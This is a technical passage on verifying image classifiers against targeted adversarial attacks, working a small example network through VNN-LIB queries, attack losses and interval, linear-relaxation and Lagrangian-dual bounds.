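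The property is a claim about all images in the input set. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, VNN-LIB can't express "for all", so the user has to negate the claim by hand. The negation of "every allowed image has a positive margin" is "some allowed image has a margin of zero or less". Only the output assertion changes. It is still a single inequality for one target, but becomes several inequalities joined with "or" if the query covers all targets at once.

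Users can easily forget this step and assert the property itself, with `(assert (> Y_0 Y_1))` as the last line. The solver then looks for an allowed image on which A beats B. The original image is one, so the answer is sat at any budget, whether or not the network is vulnerable. A user who takes sat to mean "the property holds" will wrongly think it has been proved. Those who know that sat means a violation will think the solver has found one, though they may notice that A still beats B on the supposed counterexample.

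The answers for three L-infinity budgets on the example network, assuming exact arithmetic, are:

| Budget | Smallest margin | Correct query (B ≥ A) | Strict query (B > A) | Property asserted by mistake (A > B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.1 | unsat | unsat | sat |
| 0.25 | 0 | sat | unsat | sat |
| 0.30 | −0.1 | sat | sat | sat |

At 0.25 the attacker can reach (0.65, 0.15), where A and B both have a logit of 1. The correct query includes this tie, but the strict one does not.

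Published descriptions of the format can lead to this mistake. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output condition as a safe zone, outside which verification fails. In their example, a cruise-control network must keep the car's acceleration between −3 and 1. If those limits were copied directly into a file for a VNN-COMP tool, the solver would search for an input that produces a permitted acceleration, and any useful network has such an input. Under the competition's convention, the file must instead specify an acceleration below −3 or above 1.

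An error in the input part can cause the opposite problem. If a typo makes two assertions contradict each other, for instance by requiring a pixel to be above 0.8 and below 0.4, no image satisfies them and the solver correctly returns unsat, the same result as for a real proof that the attack fails.

Two quick tests catch most of these errors. The query should be sat without the output assertion, because the input set contains at least the original image. With the assertion restored and the budget set to zero, the query should be unsat if the network ranks the true label above the target on the original image. A query that mistakenly asserts the property instead of its negation fails the second test.

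Higher-level languages can remove the manual step. Vehicle and CAISAR, a verification platform, let the user state the property with "for all" and then generate the solver's query from it. Vehicle's version of the robustness property, as Cordeiro and colleagues print it, also requires the true label's score to be strictly higher than every other label's, so a tie counts as a violation.

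## What the inequality says about the attack's success

Dvijotham and colleagues point out that if the true label has a higher logit than the target, the targeted attack has failed. The attack can also fail when the target's logit is higher than the true label's, because a third class may have a higher logit than both. Proving that the true label's logit always stays above the target's therefore rules out a successful targeted attack, but a counterexample doesn't necessarily show that the attack can succeed.

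### From targeted success to untargeted success

Take one image in the input set and count ties in the attacker's favour. Its logits may satisfy any of these conditions:

- Targeted success: z_t ≥ z_k for every class k other than t.
- Violation of the pairwise property: z_t ≥ z_y.
- Untargeted success: z_k ≥ z_y for at least one class k other than y.

If a targeted attack succeeds, the inequality is violated, because the target's logit must at least match that of every other class, including the true label y. A violation implies that an untargeted attack succeeds, because t is a class other than y. Both implications hold for each image in the input set, so any image classified as t is a counterexample, and every counterexample is a successful untargeted attack.

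If a verifier proves the pairwise property, no image in the input set gets label t. This rules out every targeted attack towards t within the budget, including methods not yet invented, because an attack can only select an image from that set.

The tie rule matters only for whether a violation implies untargeted success. When a classifier outputs t, z_t is at least z_y however the software breaks ties, so a proof is valid with any library. But if t and y are tied for the highest logit, the software may still return y, in which case the counterexample isn't a misclassification in practice.

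With only two classes, the target is the only incorrect label, so all three conditions reduce to z_t ≥ z_y. For a classifier that sorts scans into benign and malignant, proving the pairwise property is therefore the same as proving that no attack of any kind succeeds. With three or more classes, the conditions are no longer equivalent.

### Both gaps in the example network

In the example network, the pairwise property for target B holds at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, so no attacker within that budget can get label B. An attacker can still fool the classifier with the image (0.8, 0.2), which is within the budget. Its logits are (1.3, 1.2, 1.4), so the network wrongly labels it C.

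With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can reach (0.9, 0.1), which has logits (1.5, 1.6, 2.0). B's logit now exceeds A's, so this image is a counterexample, but the label is again C. This happens because increasing h1 by one unit raises A's logit by 1, B's by 2 and C's by 3, so raising h1 enough to put B above A raises C even more.

No image gets label B. B's logit is at least as high as A's only if 2 h1 ≥ h1 + h2 + 0.5, which requires h1 to be at least 0.5 because h2 is never negative. It is at least as high as C's only if 2 h1 ≥ 3 h1 − 0.4, which requires h1 to be at most 0.4. A correct and complete verifier will still report a violation at every budget from 0.25 upwards.

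The budget at which C first catches up with A is smaller. The attacker's best move is to brighten the first pixel and darken the second by the full ε, which gives h1 = 0.2 + 2ε and leaves h2 at 0.2. Then z_C − z_A = 2 h1 − h2 − 0.9 = 4ε − 0.7, which reaches zero at ε = 0.175. The three conditions therefore have three different thresholds:

| L-infinity budget | Untargeted success | Pairwise property for B | Label B reachable |
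|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.175 | No | True | No |
| From 0.175 to just below 0.25 | Yes | True | No |
| 0.25 and above | Yes | False | No |

For target C, by contrast, every counterexample is also a targeted success, because C can match A only if h1 is at least 0.45, and at that point C is already above B. The table for C would therefore have a single threshold, at 0.175. Whether a violation matters much to a targeted attacker depends on the other classes, which the pairwise inequality does not include.

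A user who receives a counterexample can run the network on it and check the label. If the label is t, the targeted attack has succeeded. If it is a third class, the user knows only that an untargeted attack succeeds. A different image in the input set might still get label t, and ruling that out requires another query.

### The exact condition for targeted success

The target wins when K − 1 inequalities hold together, one for each other class. In a VNN-LIB file, which describes the counterexample, the user simply adds an assertion for each class. For target B in the example network, the output part becomes:

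```
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_2))
```

At a budget of 0.3, the query is satisfiable with only the first assertion but unsatisfiable with both. Adding assertions can only remove counterexamples, so whenever the pairwise query is unsatisfiable, the query with more assertions is too.

The attack fails when z_k > z_t for at least one class k other than the target, so the outputs for which it fails form a union of K − 1 half-spaces. Checking the constraints one at a time, as Dvijotham and colleagues do, doesn't work for a union, because the class that scores above the target can change from image to image. In the example network, A is above B and C is below it at the original image, but A and C switch places at (0.9, 0.1). For a budget of 0.3, at least one of the two inequalities holds on every image in the input set, but neither holds on the whole set.

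Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, solve this problem by adding layers to the network. They consider properties that combine linear inequalities with "and" and "or", often called Boolean properties. An "or" is true when the largest of the quantities involved passes the test, so a max-pooling unit, which outputs its largest input, can express it. For a targeted attack, a linear layer first computes all the differences z_k − z_t, and the max unit then returns

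g(x) = the largest z_k − z_t over all classes k other than t.

The targeted attack fails on the whole input set exactly when g is positive everywhere on it. As with the logit margin, the extended network has one output, and the verifier must check whether that output can reach zero. If the inequalities were joined by "and", the network would have to compute the minimum instead of the maximum, which a max unit can do if the signs of its inputs and output are flipped.

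Verifiers that support only ReLUs can still use this construction, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). In the example network,

g = (z_A − z_B) + ReLU(z_C − z_A).

The smallest gap between the largest other logit and B's, over all images, is 0.05. B comes this close to winning at (0.625, 0.175), where the logits are (0.95, 0.9, 0.95). Encoding the gap takes one added ReLU with three classes, but would take 998 with a thousand. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a property this way doesn't make it easier to prove. The rewriting does let a single run handle properties that earlier work had to split into separate queries.

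Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, explain why such constructions are still useful. VNN-LIB allows any Boolean combination of linear constraints on the outputs, but most leading verifiers work best when the output condition uses only "and" or only "or". Their own construction adds ReLUs instead of a max unit. For the example network, the sum

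ReLU(z_A − z_B) + ReLU(z_C − z_B)

is positive exactly when A or C beats B. Unlike g, this sum stays at zero once the target has won, so it can't show how large the target's lead is.

A query for exact targeted success doesn't need the extra layers, because it joins its conditions only with "and". The layers matter more when a property mixes "and" with "or". One example from Afzal and colleagues is top-k robustness, which requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same. They show a handwritten 7 that the network classifies as a 9 after a small change. The two highest-scoring classes are 7 and 9 both before and after, so the pair of images is consistent with top-2 robustness. Another version lets the user list classes whose confusion is acceptable. For deeper combinations of "and" and "or", the added layers introduce a small approximation error, but the error is conservative,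 so a proof for the extended network still proves the original property. They tested the method on 8,870 combinations of network and property. It let them use αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier that gave them no direct way to enter such properties.

To guarantee that the target's softmax probability stays below b, Afzal and colleagues require its lead over at least one other class to stay below log(b / (1 − b)), the same margin as for a minimum probability of the true label. For b = 0.5 the margin is zero, which is exactly the condition for the targeted attack to fail. A target that never wins therefore never reaches a probability of one half, but with ten classes a target can win with a probability only slightly above 0.1. A user who worries only about confident errors could choose a higher b, such as 0.9.

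### A weighted average can prove that the target never wins

A single linear inequality can sometimes prove that the target never wins even when the pairwise property is false. Choose a weight λ_k ≥ 0 for every class other than the target, so that the weights sum to 1. A weighted average is never larger than the largest number in it. If

the sum of λ_k z_k over all classes k other than t > z_t

on some image, then at least one class beats the target there. If the inequality holds on the whole input set, the targeted attack is impossible, even if different classes beat the target on different images. The pairwise property is the case where the true label has all the weight.

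For target B in the example network, put half the weight on A and half on C:

½ z_A + ½ z_C − z_B = ½ (h1 + h2 + 0.5) + ½ (3 h1 − 0.4) − 2 h1 = h2/2 + 0.05

The h1 terms cancel. Since h2 is never negative, the average of A's and C's logits exceeds B's by at least 0.05 on every image, so B cannot win at any budget. This proof still works at a budget of 0.3, where the pairwise property is false. It needs no case analysis and fits the half-space form that Dvijotham and colleagues use, with c = (−0.5, 1, −0.5) instead of (−1, 1, 0).

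The weights can be unequal. With weight λ on A and 1 − λ on C, the difference is λ h2 + (1 − 2λ) h1 + 0.9λ − 0.4, which is positive for every image if 4/9 < λ ≤ 1/2. More weight on A works better for images with small h1, where A beats B, and more weight on C works better for images with large h1.

For some networks, no choice of weights proves that the attack fails on every image. Suppose A leads the target by 1 and C trails it by 2 on one image, while C leads by 1 and A trails by 2 on another. The targeted attack fails on both, but proving this would require A's weight to be above 2/3 for the first image and below 1/3 for the second. The max unit handles this case because it can use a different class for each image.

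If the attack fails everywhere and the set of reachable outputs is closed, bounded and convex, suitable weights exist by the minimax theorem. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The true output set of a deep network is usually not convex, but many verifiers replace it with a larger convex set. If the target never wins anywhere in that larger set, some weighted average is enough to prove it.

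A weighted-average proof also guarantees less than a pairwise proof, because it shows only that some class stays above the target, not that the true label does. That is enough for someone concerned only with the attacker's chosen label. But weighted-average proofs for several targets can't be combined to prove that the true label always wins, because that requires the true label to beat each rival.

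### What attacks optimise

A gradient-based attack raises or lowers a number called its loss or objective. Many attacks labeled "targeted" use a loss that measures the pairwise margin, so they actually search for a violation of the inequality.

The loss Carlini and Wagner recommend does correspond to targeted success. The attacker minimises

f(x) = max(M − z_t, −κ), where M is the highest logit among the classes other than t.

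With their usual setting of κ = 0, f reaches zero exactly when the target's logit is at least as high as every other logit. With a positive κ, the attacker continues until the target leads by κ. The manual for a software library of attacks, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), describes the same loss with κ added, which makes its minimum zero. It also gives an untargeted version, which compares the true label's logit with the highest other logit.

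Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven functions, each of which was supposed to be zero or negative exactly when the image gets the target label. One function tests whether the target's probability has reached 0.5, which is sufficient but not necessary when there are three or more classes. In their tests on 1,000 MNIST cases, that function found an adversarial example for the hardest target in 24% to 35% of cases, depending on how they kept the pixels valid. The chosen loss, which compares logits, found one in every case. They attribute the failures to the gradient of the softmax probability, which is tiny near the original image and far larger near an adversarial example.

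Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use the plain difference z_t − z_y. In their attack, MultiTargeted, they try to raise this difference for each target in turn, restarting each time. A positive value violates the pairwise property for that target. Despite the attack's name, they describe it as untargeted and accept any wrong label, which is legitimate because every violation is an untargeted success.

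Targeting each incorrect label separately helps because an untargeted attack can move the image toward a label it cannot reach, even when it could reach another. Gowal and colleagues give a toy example with a one-pixel image and a classifier with three linear logits. Moving the pixel in one direction narrows the gap between the true label's logit and one incorrect label's logit, but cannot close it within the perturbation limit. Moving the pixel in the other direction makes the second incorrect label's logit exceed the true label's. An untargeted attack from a random starting point goes in the wrong direction half the time, so two attempts succeed with probability 75%. One attempt for each incorrect label always succeeds. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for the untargeted attack with the same amount of computation.

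The gap between a violation and targeted success appears even in the paper's definition of a "confusing" class. The wording requires the network to classify some perturbed input as that class, but the formula requires only that the class's logit exceed the true label's. In the example network at a budget of 0.3, B is a confusing class by the formula but not by the wording.

The same distinction affected their comparison of two ImageNet networks. Xie and others had trained both against attacks with random targets and reported that the one with extra "denoise" blocks was more robust to such attacks. Under MultiTargeted, the two were about equally robust. Gowal and colleagues note that the results needn't conflict, because a network can resist attacks toward most target labels while a few wrong labels remain easy to produce. Average robustness to random targets would then improve much more than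 untargeted robustness.

AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks mentioned earlier, also uses a pairwise loss in its "targeted" components. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define one of these losses as

(z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

where z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The denominator is positive unless the top four logits are all equal, so the loss is positive exactly when z_t is above z_y. Dividing by it makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits, which matters because some defences produce such large logits that the gradient of the more common cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. It also means that the loss needs at least four classes, so nobody could use it on the example network.

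The other targeted component, a version of the FAB attack, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between the true label and the target. It also ignores the remaining classes. Croce and Hein run both components against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits for the original image, and count any wrong label as a success.

The targeted versions were chosen for their strength as untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the pairwise loss lowered accuracy more than its untargeted counterpart did for 35 of 36 networks. For one defence, switching to the pairwise loss reduced accuracy under attack from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better. None of these numbers measures how often an attacker can obtain a label chosen in advance, and a network with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack could still have many target labels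 that no attacker can reach.

Terminology adds to the confusion, since Croce and Hein use "CW loss" for the untargeted comparison of the true label with its highest rival, which Gowal and colleagues call the margin loss. The formula is a safer guide than the name. At (0.9, 0.1), where the logits are (1.5, 1.6, 2.0), the three basic objectives for true label A and target B give:

| Objective | Goal | Condition it tests | Value at (0.9, 0.1) |
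|---|---|---|---|
| Target minus true label | Zero or more | Violation | 0.1, reached |
| Highest rival of the true label minus the true label | Zero or more | Untargeted success | 0.5, reached |
| Highest rival of the target minus the target | Zero or less | Targeted success | 0.4, not reached |

The choice of objective also changes which image an attacker finds. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker who maximises z_B − z_A darkens the second pixel to 0.1 and finds a counterexample. An attacker who minimises the Carlini–Wagner loss ends at (0.625, 0.175), where A is still above B by 0.05. Even though this is the loss's minimum, it doesn't show whether the pairwise property holds. The plain difference is the right objective for finding a counterexample to that property, whether before running a verifier or inside one.

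The loss only guides the search, and the program's test for success is a separate choice. An attacker who wants label t can maximise the plain difference and still stop only when the network outputs t. To interpret a reported success rate, a reader needs to check both the loss and the test.

### Images the network already gets wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the network labels the original image correctly. If it doesn't, an untargeted attack has succeeded before any pixels are changed. The outcome of a targeted attack depends on which wrong label the network assigns.

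If the network already gives the original image label t, the target's logit is at least as large as the true label's, so the pairwise property is false at every budget, including zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that when an attacker may choose the easiest target for each image, 20% of images need no change if the classifier is 80% accurate, and these zeros make successful attacks look smaller on average.

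If the wrong label is a third class, the pairwise property may still be true. Suppose the original image in the example network were (0.8, 0.2), with true label A. The network labels it C, but A's logit exceeds B's by 0.1. Within an L-infinity budget ε around this image, that margin can fall to 0.1 − 2ε, so a verifier can prove the property for target B at any budget below 0.05. The proof is valid, since no image in that range gets label B, but it is not evidence that the network classifies this image robustly, because the network already mislabels the original.

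With (0.9, 0.1) as the original input, the property is false at budget zero, although the label is C. The network's ordinary error causes this violation, without any attack.

Someone using a verifier can catch all these cases by first running the network on the original image. In their accuracy figures, Croce and Hein count an image as a failure if the network misclassifies it without any attack. For example, FAB found no adversarial examples against one CIFAR-10 defence, and the accuracy they report under that attack is 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Counts of proved pairwise properties need a similar rule, because a proof alone doesn't show that the network classified the original image correctly.

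Some definitions avoid the problem by replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. Afzal and colleagues define standard robustness this way, requiring every allowed image to get the same label as the original. Even a misclassified image has this property at budget zero, unless labels tie, so proving the property shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Bunel and colleagues instead use the training image's given label.

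Comparing the target with the predicted class can rule out the target at larger budgets than comparing it with the true label. At (0.8, 0.2), the predicted class C leads the target B by 0.2, while the true label A leads B by only 0.1. The comparison with C therefore proves that B can't win at any budget below 0.1, while the comparison with A proves this only for budgets below 0.05.

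## Proving the inequality by bounding the worst-case margin

The pairwise property is a claim about every image in the input set, but it depends on a single number, the smallest logit margin in that set:

m_min = the minimum of z_y(x) − z_t(x) over all x in the input set

Verification is therefore an optimisation problem, and the property holds exactly when m_min is positive. Finding m_min exactly is usually too slow for deep networks, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on m_min instead, which proves the property if the bound is positive.

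### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula gives m_min directly. A ReLU network can have a different linear formula for each combination of active and inactive hidden units, and n units allow up to 2^n combinations. An attack that follows the gradient can stop at an image where every small change raises the margin, although a lower margin exists elsewhere.

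The problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also solve many well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One is satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. A small construction turns any such formula into a verification problem.

Let each pixel stand for a variable, with white (1) for true and black (0) for false. The original image is uniformly grey at 0.5 and the L-infinity budget is 0.5, so the input set contains every possible image. Set the target's logit to a constant 0, and let the true label's logit be a sum of penalties:

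- For each pixel x, add x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above 0.5, so it is zero only when the pixel is fully black or fully white.
- For each clause of the formula, add a ReLU that is positive when the clause is false. For "p or q or not r" the term is ReLU(r − p − q). On black and white pixels it equals 1 if p and q are false and r is true, and 0 otherwise.

No penalty is negative, so the margin reaches zero only on an image that makes every clause true. A verifier that decides the pairwise property for this network therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution. The network needs only one hidden layer.

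Dvijotham and colleagues give a different argument for hardness. They consider networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which use a smooth S-shaped function instead of a ReLU. They note that verifying these networks is an instance of "sigmoidal programming", a class of problems that Udell and Boyd had shown to be NP-hard. This argument is less direct, because a hard class can contain easy special cases.

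NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and some networks are easy to verify. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that a simple attack always converges to the worst image if the network has one hidden layer of smooth units and the L2 budget is small enough. The attack computes the gradient, moves the original image by the full budget in that direction, and repeats with the gradient at the new image. The budget must be less than half the length of the gradient at the original image divided by a bound on how fast the gradient can change. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong and don't fit most practical networks.

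### What a lower bound can decide

A positive lower bound proves the property, however far below m_min it lies.

A lower bound of zero or less is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. A bound of −5 isn't stronger evidence of a violation than a bound of −0.1, since a cruder method gives a lower bound for the same network.

The lowest margin an attack finds is an upper bound on m_min. When the lower bound is negative and the attack's margin is positive, the two bounds don't determine whether the inequality holds.

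### Interval bounds on the example network

The example network shows how much the choice of method matters. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2 around (0.6, 0.4), x1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.6. The earlier case analysis showed that the exact minimum margin between A and B is 0.1.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, calculates a range for each neuron's value, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. To find the highest value, it does the reverse. It then applies the ReLU to both ends of the resulting range.

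Call the values that enter the two ReLUs a1 = x1 − x2 and a2 = x1 + x2 − 0.8. These are the pre-activations. Their ranges are:

- a1: from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6
- a2: from 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.2 to 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.6

After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 0.6. The logit z_A = h1 + h2 + 0.5 is therefore at least 0.5, and z_B = 2 h1 is at most 1.2. The margin z_A − z_B is then at least 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7.

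*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as enclosing the logits in a box, then minimising the true logit minus the other one over that box. Folding the subtraction into the last layer, as before, forces h1 to have the same value in both logits. The margin is h2 − h1 + 0.5, which is at least 0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1.

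The bound is still negative because it combines h2 = 0 with h1 = 0.6, but the only image that gives h1 = 0.6 is (0.8, 0.2), where h2 = 0.2. Interval bounds omit such connections at every layer, so they usually get looser as a network gets deeper. On a toy set of 400 points, Baharlouei and colleagues found that interval bounds failed for 13 points on a two-layer network and for 21 on an equivalent three-layer one. The extra layer only merged two labels for suspicious inputs into one. The layers that encode "and" and "or" properties could weaken a bound in the same way.

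### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

A linear relaxation keeps more of the connection between hidden units by expressing each one in terms of the pixels. For inputs from −0.2 to 0.6, the graph of a ReLU is flat at zero until the input reaches 0, then rises with slope 1 to (0.6, 0.6).

A straight line from the left end of the graph, (−0.2, 0), to its right end, (0.6, 0.6), never passes below it. The slope of this line is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so

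ReLU(a) ≤ 0.75 (a + 0.2) = 0.75a + 0.15 for every a between −0.2 and 0.6.

Any line through the origin with a slope α from 0 to 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU, meaning ReLU(a) ≥ αa for every a. The line matches the ReLU for a ≤ 0 when α = 0 and for a ≥ 0 when α = 1. For slopes in between, it touches the graph only at the origin.

Because h1 has a negative sign in the margin, a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line for h1. It needs a lower line for h2, which has a positive sign:

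h2 − h1 + 0.5 ≥ αa2 − (0.75a1 + 0.15) + 0.5

Substituting the pixels turns the right-hand side into

(α − 0.75) x1 + (α + 0.75) x2 + 0.35 − 0.8α

With slope α = 1, this is 0.25 x1 + 1.75 x2 − 0.45. Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at the darkest allowed image, (0.4, 0.2), where it equals 0.1 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0. This improves on the interval bound but doesn't prove the property, because a margin of zero would be a tie.

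With α = 0.75, the first pixel's term cancels, leaving 1.5 x2 − 0.25. Since x2 is at least 0.2, the margin is at least 0.05, which proves the property.

A slope of 0.75 gives the best bound, 0.05. For a slope α up to 0.75, the bound is 0.2α − 0.1, and above 0.75 it is 0.2 − 0.2α. Any slope strictly between 0.5 and 1 gives a positive bound, which is enough for a proof. Slope 0 gives −0.1, the same as the interval bound.

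The methods also differ in the largest budget they can handle. Repeating the calculations with a general ε gives the last column:

| Method | Bound at budget 0.2 | Proves the property for budgets below |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each logit | −0.7 | 0.0625 |
| Intervals on the folded margin | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| Lines, lower slope 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lines, best lower slope | 0.05 | about 0.222 |
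| Exact minimum | 0.1 | 0.25 |

### The Lagrangian dual

Dvijotham and colleagues compute their bounds with a different method, which works for almost any activation function. They treat the values at every layer as variables and the network's calculations as equations connecting them. They then replace the equations with penalty terms in the objective. Each term is the difference between the two sides of an equation, multiplied by a freely chosen number called a Lagrange multiplier.

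In the example, the equations to drop are a1 = x1 − x2 and a2 = x1 + x2 − 0.8. With multipliers p and q, and keeping to the form that minimises the margin, the new objective is

ReLU(a2) − ReLU(a1) + 0.5 + p (a1 − (x1 − x2)) + q ((x1 + x2 − 0.8) − a2)

The variables a1 and a2 may now take any values between −0.2 and 0.6, regardless of the pixels. When the network processes an image, both brackets are zero and the objective equals the true margin. The minimum is therefore taken over every true margin, along with many values that no image produces. Adding values to a set cannot raise its minimum, so the result is a lower bound on the true margin for any p and q, including negative ones. This property is called weak duality.

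Dropping the equations also makes the minimisation easy, since no term involves variables from more than one layer. The problem splits into small pieces:

- For the first unit, minimise p a1 − ReLU(a1). This function is made of two straight pieces, so it is enough to check a1 = −0.2, 0 and 0.6.
- For the second unit, minimise ReLU(a2) − q a2 by checking the same three values.
- For the pixels, minimise the linear function q (x1 + x2 − 0.8) − p (x1 − x2) over the input set.

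Adding the three minima to 0.5 gives the bound:

| p | q | First unit | Second unit | Pixels | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.05 |

Setting the multipliers to zero gives the interval bound. The last two rows give the linear relaxation, where p is the slope of the upper line and q is the slope of the lower line. Poorly chosen multipliers can make the bound too loose to prove the inequality, but the bound remains valid.

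A deeper network needs a second set of multipliers for the equations that connect each unit's output to its pre-activation. Each hidden output then appears in its own linear term, and the sign of its coefficient determines which end of its range is optimal. For sigmoid units, the candidates for the optimal pre-activation are the ends of its interval and any points inside it where the derivative of the objective is zero.

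In this form, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers (convex when maximising), so any local optimum is also global. Dvijotham and colleagues optimise the multipliers with a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks, which gives a valid bound whenever it is stopped. The bound depends heavily on the ranges given to the hidden units. Interval arithmetic supplies initial ranges, and running the same dual method on individual hidden units can narrow them.

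The bound holds for any multipliers, which need not be optimal or satisfy constraints of their own, so a neural network can be trained to predict them. In their follow-up on learned verifiers, Dvijotham and colleagues trained one network to classify images and another to produce multipliers from the classifier's internal values and the label. Computing a bound then takes one pass through the second network instead of a new optimisation for each image. Inaccurate predictions loosen the bound but can't make it wrong.

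### Linear programming, CROWN and α-CROWN

The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle with corners (−0.2, 0), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Ehlers's 2017 linear-programming relaxation lets each unit take any value in its triangle and minimises the margin subject to those constraints. In the example, the minimum margin is 0.05, at the image (0.6, 0.2). At that image, a1 is 0.4, so the real h1 is also 0.4, but the triangle allows 0.45.

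This agrees with the best dual bound, and Dvijotham and colleagues prove that it always does for ReLU networks. Their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program, but it also handles smooth activations and needs no general linear-programming solver.

CROWN, a bound-propagation method from 2018, and its successor α-CROWN use the straight lines directly. They start with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs and replace each output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if it is negative. This gives a linear function of the pre-activations, which are themselves linear in the previous layer's outputs. They repeat this step until only the pixels remain, and the dual-norm formula then gives the minimum of the resulting function over the input set. To draw the lines, the verifier needs an interval for every hidden unit, which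 it computes by treating that unit as the output of a shorter network.

CROWN sets the lower slopes with a heuristic, while α-CROWN treats them as parameters and raises the bound by gradient ascent. In the example, a rule that minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU would choose slope 1, because the interval extends further above zero than below it. That slope gives a bound of 0, and gradient ascent on the slope reaches 0.05.

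If the intervals for the hidden units stay fixed, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program, since every such bound follows from the triangles. α-CROWN can also narrow the intervals by optimising separate slopes for them. According to Chiu and colleagues, Salman and others showed in 2019 that for an L-infinity box these linear bounds are essentially the best possible among methods that relax each unit separately. Closing the remaining gap, from 0.05 to 0.1 in the example, requires reasoning about several units together or splitting the problem into cases.

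Current tools still depend on these bounds. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2025. Its developers explain in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that it computes linear bounds on a GPU and combines them with branch and bound, which systematically splits the problem into cases. PyRAT and CORA, which placed third and fourth, instead enclose the possible values in zonotopes, shapes obtained by applying a linear map to a box. Zonotopes can therefore also capture relationships between the values of different units.

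### The 2018 experiments

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the dual method on classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 under L-infinity budgets. They focused on smooth activations, tanh and sigmoid, because for ReLUs the method reduces to a linear program that others had already studied. Each verification problem paired one test image with one target label, and each method had 300 seconds per problem.

The adversarial error rate is the share of test images that some allowed change can push to a wrong label. The verifier gave an upper bound on this rate, and a gradient-based attack gave a lower bound. For budgets up to about 2 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale (about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1), the two bounds nearly met, so the true error rate was known almost exactly.

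The researchers compared their method with a semidefinite method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which handles only networks with one hidden layer. The semidefinite method produced a nontrivial bound only for the smallest network, with 20 hidden units. It needs to run only once per pair of labels, not once per image, so the researchers spread its running time over the images.

They also verified networks trained to resist attacks, and reported what they believed to be the first nontrivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, although they called that model's quality "rather poor". Raghunathan's group, and Kolter and Wong, had obtained stronger guarantees at a budget of 0.1, about 26 pixel units, by training networks specifically to make the verifier's bound tight. The dual method could be applied to a network trained by any method, but its bounds were useful only for much smaller changes.

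### L2 budgets

Changing the budget to an L2 ball of radius 0.2 shrinks the intervals in the example from [−0.2, 0.6] to about [−0.083, 0.483]. Both pre-activations equal 0.2 at the original image. Each is a sum or difference of the two pixels, so its weights have an L2 norm of √2. By the dual-norm formula, each can change by at most 0.2 × √2, or about 0.283, in either direction.

Even the interval bound is now enough for a proof, because 0 − 0.483 + 0.5 is about 0.017. The upper line has slope 0.483/0.566, or about 0.854, and passes through 0.071 at zero. The best lower slope is also 0.854. The margin is then at least

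0.854 (a2 − a1) + 0.429 = 1.707 x2 − 0.254

and since x2 can't fall below 0.2 in the ball, the bound is about 0.088. The exact minimum is again 0.1, at the image (0.6, 0.2).

The lines give a slightly loose bound because they must hold for every pair of pre-activations in a square, where each can lie anywhere in its own interval. The attacker can reach only the pairs in a disc inside that square, and the disc does not include, for example, the corner where a1 = 0.483 and a2 = −0.083.

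With two units the loss is small, but it grows with the number of units, as it did when a box replaced the ball of input images. In a worked example from the 2025 paper by Chiu and colleagues, the minimum output of a three-layer network with two pixels is −√2, or about −1.41, on a disc of radius 1, while ordinary bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2. They prove that for a layer of n units with a ball centred at zero, the constant term of the linear bound can be up to √n times too large.

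### Lipschitz certificates

A much simpler method exists for L2. A Lipschitz constant K for the logit margin is a number such that changing the image by an L2 distance r never changes the margin by more than K × r. The attack fails throughout the ball if

z_y(x0) − z_t(x0) > K ε,

that is, if the clean margin is larger than the greatest possible drop.

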